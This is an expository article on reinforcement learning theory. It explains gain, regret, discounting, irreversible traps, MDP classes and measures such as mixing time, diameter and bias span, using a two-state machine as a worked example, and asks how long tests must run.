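# Mixing time, ergodicity and irreversible traps: when short-horizon learning guarantees hold in the long run

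## What a learning guarantee promises and over what period

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting. The program (the agent, or learner) picks an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. It then adjusts its choices to collect more reward over time. Two kinds of evidence usually support the claim that such a learner performs well. One is a track record of good rewards over some number of steps. The other is a theorem, typically showing that the reward the learner gives up while learning grows slowly. Each applies to a particular period, and anyone deciding whether to leave the learner running for years needs to know what the evidence implies beyond that period.

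A machine with two states illustrates the difficulty. It yields a reward of 1 per step while Working and 0 while Broken. At each step, a Working machine breaks with probability q, and a Broken one is repaired with probability p. Suppose q = 0.001. A 100-step test that starts with the machine Working will then show no breakdown about nine times in ten (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). If p is 0.009, the machine will be Working 90% of the time in the long run. If p is 0, it will break after 1,000 steps on average and never yield a reward again. A test with no breakdown is equally likely in both cases, so it provides no evidence about p.

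### Gain, horizon and regret

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The next state depends only on the current state and action. For example, a machine that is Working now is Working at the next step with probability 0.999, regardless of its earlier history. Suppose the learner can choose between two settings for the machine, "fast", which has breakdown probability q, and "safe", which has none. Both give a reward of 1 while the machine works, and the learner does not know which setting is which. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation, such as "always fast".

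The gain of a policy is its long-run average reward per step from a given starting state. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, write it as the limit of the expected total reward over T steps, divided by T, as T goes to infinity. Under "always fast", breakdowns and repairs balance in the long run. If w is the share of time the machine spends Working, then w·q = (1 − w)·p, which gives w = p/(p + q) = 0.009/0.010 = 0.9. "Always safe", starting from Working, has a gain of 1.

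Gain, the long-run average reward per step, does not depend on rewards received over any finite period. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) gives an example with a three-state loop and an exit to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. One route to the exit subtracts K from the total reward, and another, one step longer, adds 2. Both routes have a gain of 1, however large K is. A learner can therefore be proven to reach the best gain and still lose any finite amount of reward on the way.

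Most of the field instead works with discounted reward, which gives little weight to the distant future. A discount factor γ below 1 multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, so at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. As Dewanto and Gallagher set out, an agent that discounts this way values the future exactly as if the process had a probability of 1 − γ of ending permanently at each step. Such a process lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, here 100, which is the usual measure of the effective horizon, or how far ahead the agent looks in practice. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, instead define the effective horizon as the number of steps after which at most a share ε of the total weight remains. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1%, that is 459 steps. On either definition, an event 5,000 steps away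 has practically no effect on what the agent does now.

Regret measures the reward a learner loses by having to learn. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, define it as T times the best gain, minus the reward the learner collected over all T steps, including those where it made mistakes. If the best policy earns 1 per step and the learner has 940 after 1,000 steps, its regret is 60, or 0.06 per step. With rewards between 0 and 1, regret grows at worst in proportion to T, as *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes* (2019) notes. The useful guarantee is sublinear regret, which means the loss per step goes to zero as T grows. For instance, a regret of 2√T is 200 after 10,000 steps (0.02 per step) and 2,000 after a million (0.002 per step).

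### Which mistakes a learner can undo

If p is 0, Broken becomes a trap, meaning a state or set of states that the learner cannot leave and in which the best achievable gain is lower than it was before entry. The best achievable gain is 1 from Working and 0 from Broken. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines a trap as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow linearly. The two definitions agree for this machine, since every step after the breakdown adds 1 to regret. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026), which deals with planners that steer toward a goal, similarly defines an irreversible outcome as a set of states that the agent cannot leave and that does not contain the goal.

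The clause about gain is necessary in the definition because a permanent state is not always a trap. If the machine had no safe setting, every policy would eventually break it. Broken would still be permanent, but the best gain from Working would also be 0, so there would be no trap. Regret against a best gain of 0 can never be positive. By this standard, a learner that breaks the machine in ten steps does as well as one that keeps it running for a million, so accounting for how long the machine lasts requires a different measure.

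Theorists classify MDPs by how freely an agent can move between states. The first four conditions below follow the definitions in *REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2012).

| Class | Condition | A machine that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Ergodic | Every policy keeps visiting every state | Both settings can break it; repair happens by itself (p > 0) |
| Unichain | Every policy ends up in a single recurring set of states, perhaps after passing through others | The same, plus a state New that the machine leaves at the first step and never regains |
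| Communicating | For every pair of states, some policy leads from one to the other | It has a safe setting; when it is Broken, the operator chooses between repairing and waiting |
| Weakly communicating | Communicating, apart from states that every policy leaves for good or never visits | The previous machine, plus New |
| Multichain | There may be several closed regions with different best gains | It has a safe setting and no repair (p = 0) |

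*Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) gives the nesting as ergodic within unichain within weakly communicating within multichain, but communicating does not fit into that sequence. For example, the machine with optional repair is communicating but not unichain. Under the policy "safe while Working, wait while Broken", the machine stays forever in whichever state it starts in, so the MDP is not unichain. Yet a learner following this policy from Broken can still leave that state by switching policy and ordering a repair.

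Dewanto and Gallagher point out that the literature also uses "multichain" in two senses: strictly, for an MDP in which some policy has two or more separate recurring sets, and loosely, for any MDP. Whether mistakes can be permanent depends on whether the MDP is weakly communicating. Yu and Heidt observe that if it is, some policy can always recover from a poor decision, but if it isn't, a decision may commit the process to a worse regime permanently. Their examples are a robot that descends a slope too steep to climb again and one that takes a risky route and damages its own components.

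The transition graph, a list of the states each action can lead to, is enough to find this boundary, even if the probabilities are unknown. The MDP is communicating if some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an equivalent test, which is that a policy that gives every action some probability must keep returning to every state.

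If that fails, the next step is to look for closed groups, which are sets of mutually reachable states that no action can leave. An MDP with two or more closed groups is not weakly communicating. If there is only one, the MDP is weakly communicating unless some policy can stay out of that group forever. To check this, Feinberg and Yang's algorithm in *Polynomial Classification Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes* removes every action that might lead into the group, adds to the group any state that has no actions left, and repeats. In the machine with p = 0 and a safe setting, the only closed group is Broken. Removing "fast" leaves Working with "safe", so Working stays outside the group and the MDP is not weakly communicating. Without the safe setting, Working loses all its actions and joins the group, so the MDP is weakly communicating. Yu and Heidt use a method by the mathematician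 John Bather that extends this elimination level by level until it has listed every region in which the process could settle.

These checks run in polynomial time, but no polynomial-time check for the unichain condition is known. Tsitsiklis proved in *NP-Hardness of checking the unichain condition in average cost MDPs* that deciding whether the condition fails is NP-complete. The arrows showing which moves between states are possible are not enough to decide it. Feinberg and Yang describe four states with three actions each, where every action leads to a different one of the other states. One policy can then alternate between states 1 and 2 if it starts in either, and between 3 and 4 otherwise, which creates two separate recurring sets. Now let each action split evenly between two of the other three states. The arrows are the same as before, but every recurring set must now contain at least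 three of the four states, so there cannot be two separate ones. Someone judging the risk of permanent mistakes can do without the unichain test.

The graph shows which choices are permanent, but whether a permanent choice is a trap depends on the rewards. As *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out, the best gain can be the same from every state even when the MDP is not communicating. For example, a machine that can move once, for good, to a second site where the reward is also 1 loses nothing by moving. Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs*, call an action "gain-dropping" when the expected best gain after it is below the best gain before it. With p = 0, "fast" is gain-dropping: the best gain is 1 before it and an expected 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999 after it, so one press of the button loses an expected thousandth of all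 future reward.

Some apparent traps are false alarms because the learner can never reach them. In the Atari game Breakout, a brick wall with a hole in the middle is a valid configuration, but no sequence of play that starts from a dense wall can produce it. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018) use this example in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* to show how easily a designer can include unreachable states. Such states still cause problems for some learning algorithms.

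Papers define "ergodic" differently, and the important difference here is whether the condition must hold for every policy or only for some policy. For Bartlett and Tewari, it means that every policy reaches every state. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* also requires that the process not run in a fixed cycle. Cohen and colleagues call an environment ergodic if any state can be reached from any other under some policy, which is the definition of communicating. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ergodic Markov chains, ergodic MDPs and ergodic reward processes, where the last concerns whether one long run matches the average over many runs. A theorem that assumes ergodicity in Bartlett and Tewari's sense excludes a machine with a safe setting, because the policy "always safe" never visits Broken again, while one that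 assumes it in Cohen's sense excludes only machines with no way back.

Real settings may not satisfy even the weaker assumption. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) criticize researchers for routinely assuming unichain or communicating MDPs, although nobody can return to an earlier state of the world. Common benchmarks obscure this problem because restarting after each episode makes them communicating. Similarly, a tester who replaces the machine after every breakdown is testing with p = 1, whatever the value of p in service.

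### The best from the start and the best from here

Regret as defined above compares the learner with the best policy from the starting state. Many other guarantees, including asymptotic optimality, compare it with the best it could still do from its current situation. Strong asymptotic optimality, as Cohen and colleagues state it, requires the gap between the best value obtainable after the history so far and the learner's own value to shrink to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment. That history includes the learner's mistakes. They describe an agent in a trap as "(finally) acting optimally", and it meets the standard because the best policy from inside the trap does just as poorly.

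The two measures can give opposite results. Suppose the machine has p = 0, the learner always uses the fast setting, and the breakdown comes after 1,000 steps. By step 10,000, the best policy from the start has collected 10,000 and the learner 1,000, so the learner's regret is 9,000, or 0.9 per step and rising toward 1. The other measure compares policies from the learner's current state, here with γ = 0.99. While the machine works, "always fast" is worth about 91 in discounted reward and "always safe" is worth 100, a shortfall of 9%. After the breakdown both are worth 0, so there is no shortfall. The average shortfall over the 10,000 steps is therefore below 1%, and it keeps falling with every further step, even though the learner has learned nothing and destroyed the machine.

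Much of the theory of discounted learning evaluates the learner from its current state. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (2020) defines regret as the sum of the value gaps at the states the learner visits. A related measure, the sample complexity of exploration, counts the steps at which the gap exceeds a tolerance. Once the machine is Broken for good, neither total grows. Jaksch and colleagues had pointed out the difference in a footnote, using the extreme case γ = 0, where any policy that takes the largest immediate reward has zero regret along its own path, even if it never moves to the states with good rewards.

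*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) shows that eventual optimality implies sublinear regret if the environment is recoverable and the discount function is suitable. Recoverability means, roughly, that a learner can always get back to a position about as good as the one the optimal policy would have reached. Without recoverability, even the policy that is optimal for discounted reward may have linear regret.

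The machine example shows how if the safe setting gives a reward of 0.9 instead of 1, with q = 0.001 and p = 0 as before. At γ = 0.99, "fast" is worth about 91 and "safe" is worth 90. The optimal discounted policy therefore chooses "fast", eventually breaks the machine with probability 1, and has a gain of 0 when 0.9 was available. This policy is optimal even when the breakdown probability is known, so further learning would not help. "Safe" is optimal for every γ above roughly 0.991, which corresponds to an effective horizon of about 112 steps. Every finite MDP has such a threshold, above which one policy stays optimal (Dewanto and Gallagher trace the result to David Blackwell), but a learner that does not know the breakdown probability cannot calculate it.

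There is still a serious case for measuring regret from the learner's current situation. Bowling and Elelimy propose to take each situation the agent reaches, ask how much more it would have earned by switching to some alternative policy from there, and require the average of these regrets to go to zero. This needs no assumption about the environment, and an agent that randomises enough can estimate it from its own experience. If the world cannot be restarted, nobody can know what a different policy would have earned from the start. They concede that their measure cannot rank agents, since two agents end up in different situations and each is compared only with alternatives available from its own. That limitation seems acceptable for checking whether a running learner is adapting, but it is serious when deciding whether to switch the learner on, because an agent that ruins its surroundings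 and then copes well can score as well as one that ruined nothing.

Measuring regret from the start avoids that problem, but Bartlett and Tewari note that no algorithm can guarantee low regret of this kind for MDPs in general, because the learner may enter a state from which it can't reach the best rewards. Readers therefore need to establish what kind of environment the learner faces before giving any bound much weight.

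### The order of the checks

Recovery time, the number of steps the process needs to recover from one bad choice, comes first. Measures of it include the mixing time (how long it takes under a fixed policy for the current state to stop depending on the starting state), the diameter (the expected travel time between the two states that are hardest to connect) and the bias span (the largest difference in total reward that the starting state can make). Recovery time determines how long a test must be. With p = 0.009, a repair takes 111 steps on average and breakdowns come about 1,000 steps apart, so a run of 100 steps will usually contain neither. If there is a regret bound, the next step is to divide it by T to see how long the learner must run before the bound on loss per step is small enough to accept, which may be far longer than any test.

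All of this assumes that recovery time is finite. The next step is to look for traps, using the transition graph if one is available, because the earlier figures stop applying once the learner takes a single action that permanently lowers the best long-run average reward it can achieve. If whoever is judging the guarantee can't rule out traps, they still have to decide what to add: a reset, prior knowledge of which actions are dangerous, or a mentor, meaning a person or trusted policy that the learner can ask to choose or demonstrate an action.

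## How to measure how long a mistake lasts

Suppose two copies of the machine run side by side, one Working at the start and one Broken. How long the bad start matters depends on what we compare. We can ask when the two machines become about equally likely to be Working, when their average earnings agree, how much their total rewards differ over all time, or how quickly an operator could get the second machine into the state of the first. Each question has its own measure, and the answers can differ by a factor of thousands. In the first example below, p and q are both 0.01, so the machine spends half its time Working and its gain is 0.5.

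### Four measures on one machine

The mixing time concerns only the states. After t steps, a machine that started Working is Working with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98ᵗ, and one that started Broken is Working with probability 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.98ᵗ, where 0.98 is 1 − p − q. In both cases, the distribution over states approaches the stationary distribution, which is the long-run share of time spent in each state. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Here, the distance from the stationary distribution is 0.5 × 0.98ᵗ. The mixing time is the first t at which this distance is at most 1/4 from every starting state, which is 35 steps.

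The threshold of 1/4 is a convention, and little depends on it. After k mixing times the distance is at most 2⁻ᵏ, so seven mixing times (245 steps here) bring it below 1%. Papers also differ in which distributions they compare, and this matters more. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann, 2024) measures the distance to the long-run distribution from the same starting state. This makes no difference for most policies, but it does for "always safe" on a machine that has no repair. The machine never changes state, so the policy's mixing time is 1 under the paper's definition. Under the definition used here it is infinite, because two machines that start in different states stay in different states.

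Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced a version based on average reward. As defined in *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times* (Riemer, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021), the ε-return mixing time is the smallest number of steps h such that, from every starting state and over every period of h steps or longer, the expected average reward is within ε of the gain. A machine that starts Working earns an average of 0.5 + 25 × (1 − 0.98ʰ)/h per step over h steps, which gives a mixing time of 249 steps for ε = 0.1 and 2,500 steps for ε = 0.01.

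These numbers are much larger than 35 because the average includes the early steps. The good start adds about 25 units of reward, nearly all in the first 200 steps, and after that a longer run only spreads them over more steps. Jaksch and colleagues note that it is easy to construct MDPs with diameter D in which this time is about D/ε.

The extra 25 is the bias of the Working state. Under a given policy, the bias of a state is the sum, over all future steps, of the expected reward minus the gain. From Working the terms are 0.5, 0.49, 0.4802 and so on, which add up to 25. From Broken the sum is −25. The bias span is the difference between the highest and lowest bias, so starting Working instead of Broken is worth 50 units of reward in total. (If the process runs in a fixed cycle, the partial sums never settle, and the definition uses their running average instead.)

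The diameter measures how long it takes to travel between states on purpose. For each pair of states, some policy gets from the first to the second in the fewest expected steps, and the diameter is the largest of these expected times. If there are two states and the chance of switching is at most 0.01 per step in either direction, each journey takes 100 steps on average under the best policy, so the diameter is 100. Large environments can't have very small diameters. Jaksch and colleagues prove that the diameter is at least log_A(S) − 3 with S states and A actions, which is 3 for a million states and ten actions.

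### When repair becomes rare

If the repair probability drops to 0.000001 and the breakdown probability stays at 0.01, a repair takes a million steps on average, so the diameter rises from 100 to a million. The mixing time rises only to 138, because the machine is soon almost certainly Broken whichever state it starts in, and that is also its long-run condition. If the repair probability is exactly 0, the mixing time is still 138, but the diameter is infinite.

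Fast mixing under a fixed policy means that the starting state soon stops mattering. This is also true when every starting state leads quickly to the same trap, so fast mixing does not show that a policy is safe.

Suppose the operator can also choose "safe", which never breaks the machine, and repair still happens by itself with probability 0.000001 per step. "Always safe" has a gain of 1, but its mixing time is 1.39 million steps, because a machine that starts Broken takes that long to have a 3/4 chance of being Working. "Always fast" mixes ten thousand times faster but has a gain of 0.0001.

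| Measure | Depends on | p = q = 0.01 | "Fast", p = 0.000001 | "Safe", p = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | Transitions, policy, rewards | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Mixing time | Transitions, policy | 35 | 138 | 1.39 million |
| 0.1-return mixing time | Transitions, policy, rewards | 249 | 1,000 | 10 million |
| Bias span | Transitions, policy, rewards | 50 | 100 | 1 million |
| Diameter | Transitions | 100 | 1 million | 1 million |

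The bias span also depends heavily on the policy. Under "fast", a Working machine has only about 100 good steps ahead of it, so a breakdown reduces total reward by about 100. Under "safe", the same breakdown reduces it by a million. Theorems about learning mostly use the optimal span, which is the bias span of an optimal policy. It depends only on the transitions and rewards, because these determine what is optimal. Of the four measures, it comes closest to how much reward is lost through one mistake.

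A general inequality explains why the mixing time does not reflect the long stay in Broken. It applies to any region where the policy spends at most half its time in the long run. Let L be the average length of a stay there. If the process starts inside the region, with its states weighted by their long-run shares, the probability that it leaves within t steps is at most t/L. Before step L/4, more than 3/4 of the probability is still inside, compared with at most 1/2 in the long run, so the distance from the long-run distribution exceeds 1/4. The mixing time is therefore at least L/4.

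On the first machine, Working is such a region. Stays there last 100 steps, and the bound is 25, while the true value is 35. On the second machine, stays in Broken last a million steps, but the inequality does not apply because the policy spends 99.99% of its time there. A long stay in a bad region lengthens the mixing time only if the policy eventually spends a substantial share of its time elsewhere.

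The diameter has the opposite weakness, since it counts steps, not the reward lost during them. Suppose a Broken machine earns 0.9 per step, with p = 0.01 and the safe setting available. The diameter is still 100, but a breakdown now reduces total reward by only 10. For this reason, *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* replaces the diameter with a "maximum expected hitting cost", which adds up the reward given up on the way from one state to another. Designers sometimes add artificial rewards as hints to speed up learning, and the thesis shows that a standard way of doing this can change the hitting cost by at most a factor of two.

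### Which measures bound which

With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal span is at most the diameter, D. An agent in the state with the lowest bias can reach the state with the highest bias in at most D expected steps and behave optimally from there. It earns at least 0 per step on the way, so compared with earning the gain at every step, it loses at most D times the gain in expectation. The gain is at most 1, so the two biases differ by at most D.

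The argument proves a tighter bound, gain times D, and the span equals this bound in all three columns of the table: 0.5 × 100 = 50, 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100, and 1 × 1,000,000 = 1,000,000. (In the middle column, "fast" has to be the only setting, which makes it optimal.) A low gain therefore keeps the span small relative to D, because there is little to lose when even the best policy earns little.

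The optimal span is also at most a constant times the mixing time. Under a policy with mixing time τ, the distributions from any two starting states are each within 1/4 of the stationary one after τ steps, so they are within 1/2 of each other. One can therefore simulate the two processes jointly so that they are in the same state with probability at least 1/2, and move together from then on. If they have not met, they meet by the end of the next τ steps with probability at least 1/2. Before they meet, their rewards differ by at most 1 per step, so the expected total difference is at most τ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2τ. For the first machine, this bound is 70 and the true span is 50.

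Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL*, state the relation with a constant of 3 and the uniform mixing time, which is the largest mixing time of any policy. They add that this quantity and the diameter can both be arbitrarily larger than the span. The uniform mixing time is infinite if even one bad policy never mixes. For example, suppose the operator has a safe setting and has to order repairs. A policy that uses "safe" while the machine is Working and never repairs it when it is Broken keeps the machine forever in the state where it started.

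The span gives an upper bound on the ε-return mixing time. By the definition of bias, the expected total reward over T steps is T times the gain, plus the bias of the starting state, minus the expected bias of the final state. The expected average reward per step is therefore within span/T of the gain, so span/ε steps are always enough to bring it within ε of the gain. For the first machine with ε = 0.1, this bound is 500 steps, about twice the true mixing time.

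The span can be far smaller than the diameter, as an example by Tuynman and colleagues that resembles a combination lock shows. The agent earns 1 per step in a home state and rarely falls out of it. To return, it must perform one exact sequence of actions, and any wrong action sends it back to the start of the sequence. With 11 states and 4 actions, the sequence is ten steps long and there are about a million possible sequences. An agent that knows the right one gets home in ten steps, so the optimal span is about 10. For a target accuracy of 0.01, their construction spaces the falls 6.6 million steps apart. The diameter is at least that large because it includes the time it takes to leave the home state.

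They use this environment to prove that no learner without a simulator can find near-optimal policies in a number of steps polynomial in the span and the numbers of states and actions. To be near-optimal, the learner has to know the sequence, which it can't start learning until it has fallen. The optimal span therefore measures how long a mistake lasts for an agent that already knows the way back, not for a learner making its first mistake.

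Neither the diameter nor the mixing time bounds the other in general. Suppose a process alternates strictly between two states. Each state is one step from the other, so the diameter is 1, but the process never mixes because the starting state and the parity of t always determine the current state. The mixing time can also be much larger than the diameter when the cycle is not exact. If the process stays put with probability 0.001 at each step, the diameter is about 1.001 and the mixing time is 347.

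Average reward is less sensitive to cycles. If one of the two states gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, the average reward is within 0.1 of the gain after four steps. More generally, for a fixed policy that can reach every state from every other, the time-averaged state distribution comes within 1/4 of the stationary distribution after at most 4H + 1 steps, where H is the largest expected travel time between two states under that policy. The diameter can't replace H here because it allows a different policy for each pair of states.

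A process can also mix quickly but have a large diameter. If it jumps at every step to one of 1,000 states at random, possibly the same one, it mixes in one step. Reaching a particular state takes 1,000 steps on average, so the diameter is 1,000.

### Two meanings of "diameter"

That last example contradicts a statement by Riemer and colleagues, who study agents that face a long series of tasks and measured mixing times on Atari games. They write that twice the mixing time is at least the diameter, which they define through expected travel times under the policy. With 1,000 states and random jumps, that would require 2 to be at least 1,000. The machine with p = 0.000001 and no safe setting contradicts it too, since 276 is less than a million. Both examples satisfy the paper's assumption that every policy leads to a single recurrent set and does not run in a cycle.

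The textbook they cite for the inequality uses another diameter, the graph distance. Two states are linked if the process can move from either one to the other in a single step, and the diameter is the fewest links that connect the two most distant states. If that number is large, processes started from those two states can't reach any of the same states within a few steps, so their distributions can't both be close to the stationary one. The argument is sound, but it considers only which moves are possible, not how probable they are. The graph distance is 1 in both counterexamples.

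The mistake matters to anyone who uses a short measured mixing time as evidence that no state is hard to return to. It matters less for Riemer and colleagues' main argument, that large environments with bottlenecks mix slowly, because that argument relies on the length of stays in a region, as in the L/4 bound above.

They also write that adding a tiny constant to every transition probability makes any problem satisfy their assumption and changes each policy's average reward by a similarly tiny amount. The claim about average reward is wrong when there is a trap. For the machine with a safe setting and no repair, "always safe" has a gain of 1 starting from Working. After the change, the machine breaks and is repaired with the same tiny probability, so it spends half its time Working and the gain is 0.5, however small the constant. An analyst can't smooth traps away like this, because with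 a trap even a negligible probability can make a large difference to the long run.

### Estimating the measures from data

When every important transition occurs often, we can simply count how often each action led to each state, treat the shares as probabilities, and compute the measures from them. This works less well when important transitions are rare.

Suppose the operator runs 100 copies of the machine for 1,100 steps each, with q = 0.01 and a true repair probability of 0.000001. Nearly all of them break, after about 100 steps on average. From these breakdowns, the operator can estimate q, and with it the mixing time, to within about 10%. The copies then spend about 100,000 steps Broken in total, and there is a 90% chance that none of them recovers. If none does, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that the repair probability is at most 0.00003, so the diameter is at least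 about 33,000. The data set no upper limit on the diameter, because a diameter of a million fits them almost as well as an infinite one.

Untried actions add uncertainty in both directions. If the machine has a reset button that nobody pressed while it was Broken, pressing it might repair the machine in one step or do nothing. The record could then come from an environment with a small diameter or one with a trap.

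Estimating the ε-return mixing time is circular, because its definition contains the true gain. The estimate requires a run much longer than the mixing time itself, and a run that is too short gives the wrong gain without any warning. Some early learning algorithms nevertheless require the mixing time as an input. Their designers suggested trying 1, 2, 3 and so on until the guess is large enough, but Jaksch and colleagues object that the learner cannot tell when to stop. The guesses keep growing past the true mixing time, and the guaranteed learning time becomes exponential in that value.

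The obstacle is more fundamental for the optimal span. Tuynman and colleagues prove that for any number T, there is an MDP with three states, two actions and a span of 1/2 on which every reliable method for finding a tight upper bound on the span needs more than T samples on average. A reliable method is one that fails less than about 0.9% of the time on every MDP. The result holds even with a simulator that lets the method try any action in any state.

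In their example, with some numbers filled in, the agent can stay in state 1 and earn 0.5 per step, or stay in state 2 and earn R per step on average. Getting from 2 to 1 takes one step, but the way from 1 to 2 leads through state 3, where the move to 2 succeeds on average once in a thousand tries. If R is 0.499, it is best to settle in state 1, which can be reached in one step from either of the other states, and the span is 0.5. If R is 0.501, state 2 is best, but reaching it from the other states takes about a thousand steps on average, and the span is about 501. If state 2's reward is always either 0 or 1, telling the two cases apart with a 1% error rate takes over a million samples of it. Bringing the two values of R ten times closer together multiplies the number of samples by a hundred, while the spans hardly change.

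The same example shows why a learner doesn't need to know the span. Whatever the value of R, settling in either state gives a gain within 0.001 of the best. Zurek and Chen use this in an algorithm that tries a range of effective horizons on a growing set of samples. For each horizon, it computes a lower bound on the gain of the policy it has found and an upper bound on the best gain, and it stops once some pair of bounds is close enough. The algorithm doesn't need the span in advance, but it does need a simulator and a weakly communicating MDP, so it doesn't help decide whether a mistake can be permanent.

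Assuming the diameter is finite, a finite number of samples is enough to estimate it. Tuynman and colleagues adapt a procedure that starts from a low guess for the diameter and uses the simulator to estimate all transition probabilities, with a precision that depends on the guess. It then computes the travel times between states under the most favourable probabilities consistent with the data. If the longest of these exceeds the guess, the procedure doubles the guess and collects more samples. With high probability, the result is between the true diameter D and 4D. The number of samples grows with D², which means at least a trillion samples for a diameter of a million. Without a simulator, it grows with D³.

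The procedure is certain to stop when the true diameter is finite, because favourable travel times can't exceed the diameter and the guess eventually overtakes them. A trap makes the diameter infinite. However many samples show no way out, a tiny probability of escape remains consistent with the data, and the travel time it implies is always longer than the current guess. The guess therefore keeps doubling forever, and an observer can never tell whether the diameter is infinite or finite but larger than the current guess.

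## How long a test must run when mistakes can be undone

A finite test can measure a policy's gain to any accuracy if the tester knows that nothing in the environment is permanent and knows an upper limit on the bias span, which is the most that the starting state can change total reward. The result can still be off because the run began in an unusually good or bad state, or because of luck. Longer runs reduce both errors, but repeating short runs reduces only the error from luck.

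### The effect of the starting state

Under a fixed policy, the expected average reward over h steps is within span/h of the gain, because the biases of the states in between cancel and only those of the first and last remain. (The policy must have the same gain from every state, a condition that *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* attaches to the same bound.)

The machine that breaks and recovers with probability 0.01 per step has a span of 50, so a tolerance of 0.05 requires 1,000 steps. If the machine starts Working, the actual error after 1,000 steps is 0.025. The bound is twice as large because it also covers a run that starts in the best state and ends in the worst, whereas this run is about equally likely to end in either state.

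Testers usually start with equipment in good order, so this error tends to make the policy look better than it is. They can reduce the error by discarding the beginning of the run. Dropping the first 245 steps (seven mixing times) of a 1,000-step run reduces it to about 0.0002, but the tester has to know the mixing time. Testers can also start some runs in the best available state and others in the worst, and compare the averages. After 100 steps the expected averages are 0.72 and 0.28, so the starting state clearly still affects the result. After 1,000 steps they are 0.525 and 0.475. This comparison covers only the starting states that the tester thought of and could set up.

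### Sampling noise

The result of a single run also depends on luck. The machine stays in each state for 100 steps on average, so a run of 1,000 steps contains only about ten changes of state. As a result, the average reward varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.15, which is six times the error from the starting state.

For a two-state machine that spends a share w of its time Working, the variance of the average reward over a long run of h steps is approximately w(1 − w)/h × (1 + λ)/(1 − λ), where λ is the correlation between one reward and the next. Here λ is 0.98, which makes the last factor 99, so 99 steps give about as much information as one independent observation. For 95% of runs to come within 0.05 of the gain, each must last about 38,000 steps, whereas 1,000 steps are enough to bring the error from the starting state within 0.05. Halving the tolerance doubles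 the run length needed to control the starting error and quadruples the length needed to control the noise.

Running many copies in parallel reduces the noise without a long wait, but it does not reduce the starting error. The table compares three ways to use 10,000 steps on this machine, whose gain is 0.5, when every run starts in the Working state.

| Test | Expected average reward | Standard deviation of that average |
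|---|---|---|
| 1 run of 10,000 steps | 0.503 | 0.050 |
| 10 runs of 1,000 steps | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 100 runs of 100 steps | 0.717 | 0.031 |

Single short runs vary the most of the three results. Averaging a hundred of them gives the most stable result, but also the one furthest from the gain. A tester who considered only the sampling noise in that average would be confident that the gain is above 0.65.

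These calculations require a rough estimate of how long the process's past continues to affect it. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) includes the mixing time explicitly in a bound on sampling error and estimates it from how fast the correlation between rewards fades. According to the paper, observations become nearly independent only after several mixing times. For the machine, the correlation between rewards k steps apart is 0.98ᵏ, which is 0.36 after 50 steps and below 0.01 after 228.

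However, slow changes may not show up in the rewards. If a bearing wears for 10,000 steps before the wear affects output, the rewards during those steps do not reflect it. The paper therefore recommends cross-checking the rewards against other measurements, such as features of the state.

Even then, the tester needs an upper limit on how slowly conditions change, and it has to come from outside the test. *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP using a Single Trajectory* (2024) considers agents whose observations combine something they control with background conditions they cannot influence. For any learning algorithm that is not given an upper limit on the mixing time, the paper describes a background that will probably stay constant for the whole run but varies in the long run. A delivery robot that has only worked in summer, for example, has no data on snow.

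### Choosing a discount factor

Multiplying the discounted reward by 1 − γ turns the discounted sum into a weighted average that can be compared with the gain. The biases cancel almost as before, and this average is within (1 − γ) × span of the gain. The effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) therefore replaces h, and an error of at most ε requires a horizon of span/ε. For the machine with a span of 50, a tolerance of 0.05 requires a horizon of 1,000 steps, or γ = 0.999.

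The same horizon is long enough for choosing a policy. If the best gain is the same from every state, the gain of a policy that is optimal for discounted reward falls short of the best by at most (1 − γ) times the optimal span. From every state, the weighted average of the policy with the best gain is at least that gain minus (1 − γ) times the span. The discounted-optimal policy's weighted average is at least as high from every state, so the same lower limit applies to it. Its gain is the long-run average of its weighted averages at the states it visits, so its gain can't be below that limit either.

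An agent that plans h steps ahead, carries out the whole plan and then plans again earns at most span/h less per step than the best long-run average reward. Over each block of h steps, the policy that achieves this average would earn at least h times the average, minus the span, and the agent's own plan does at least as well.

### How a short horizon picks the wrong policy

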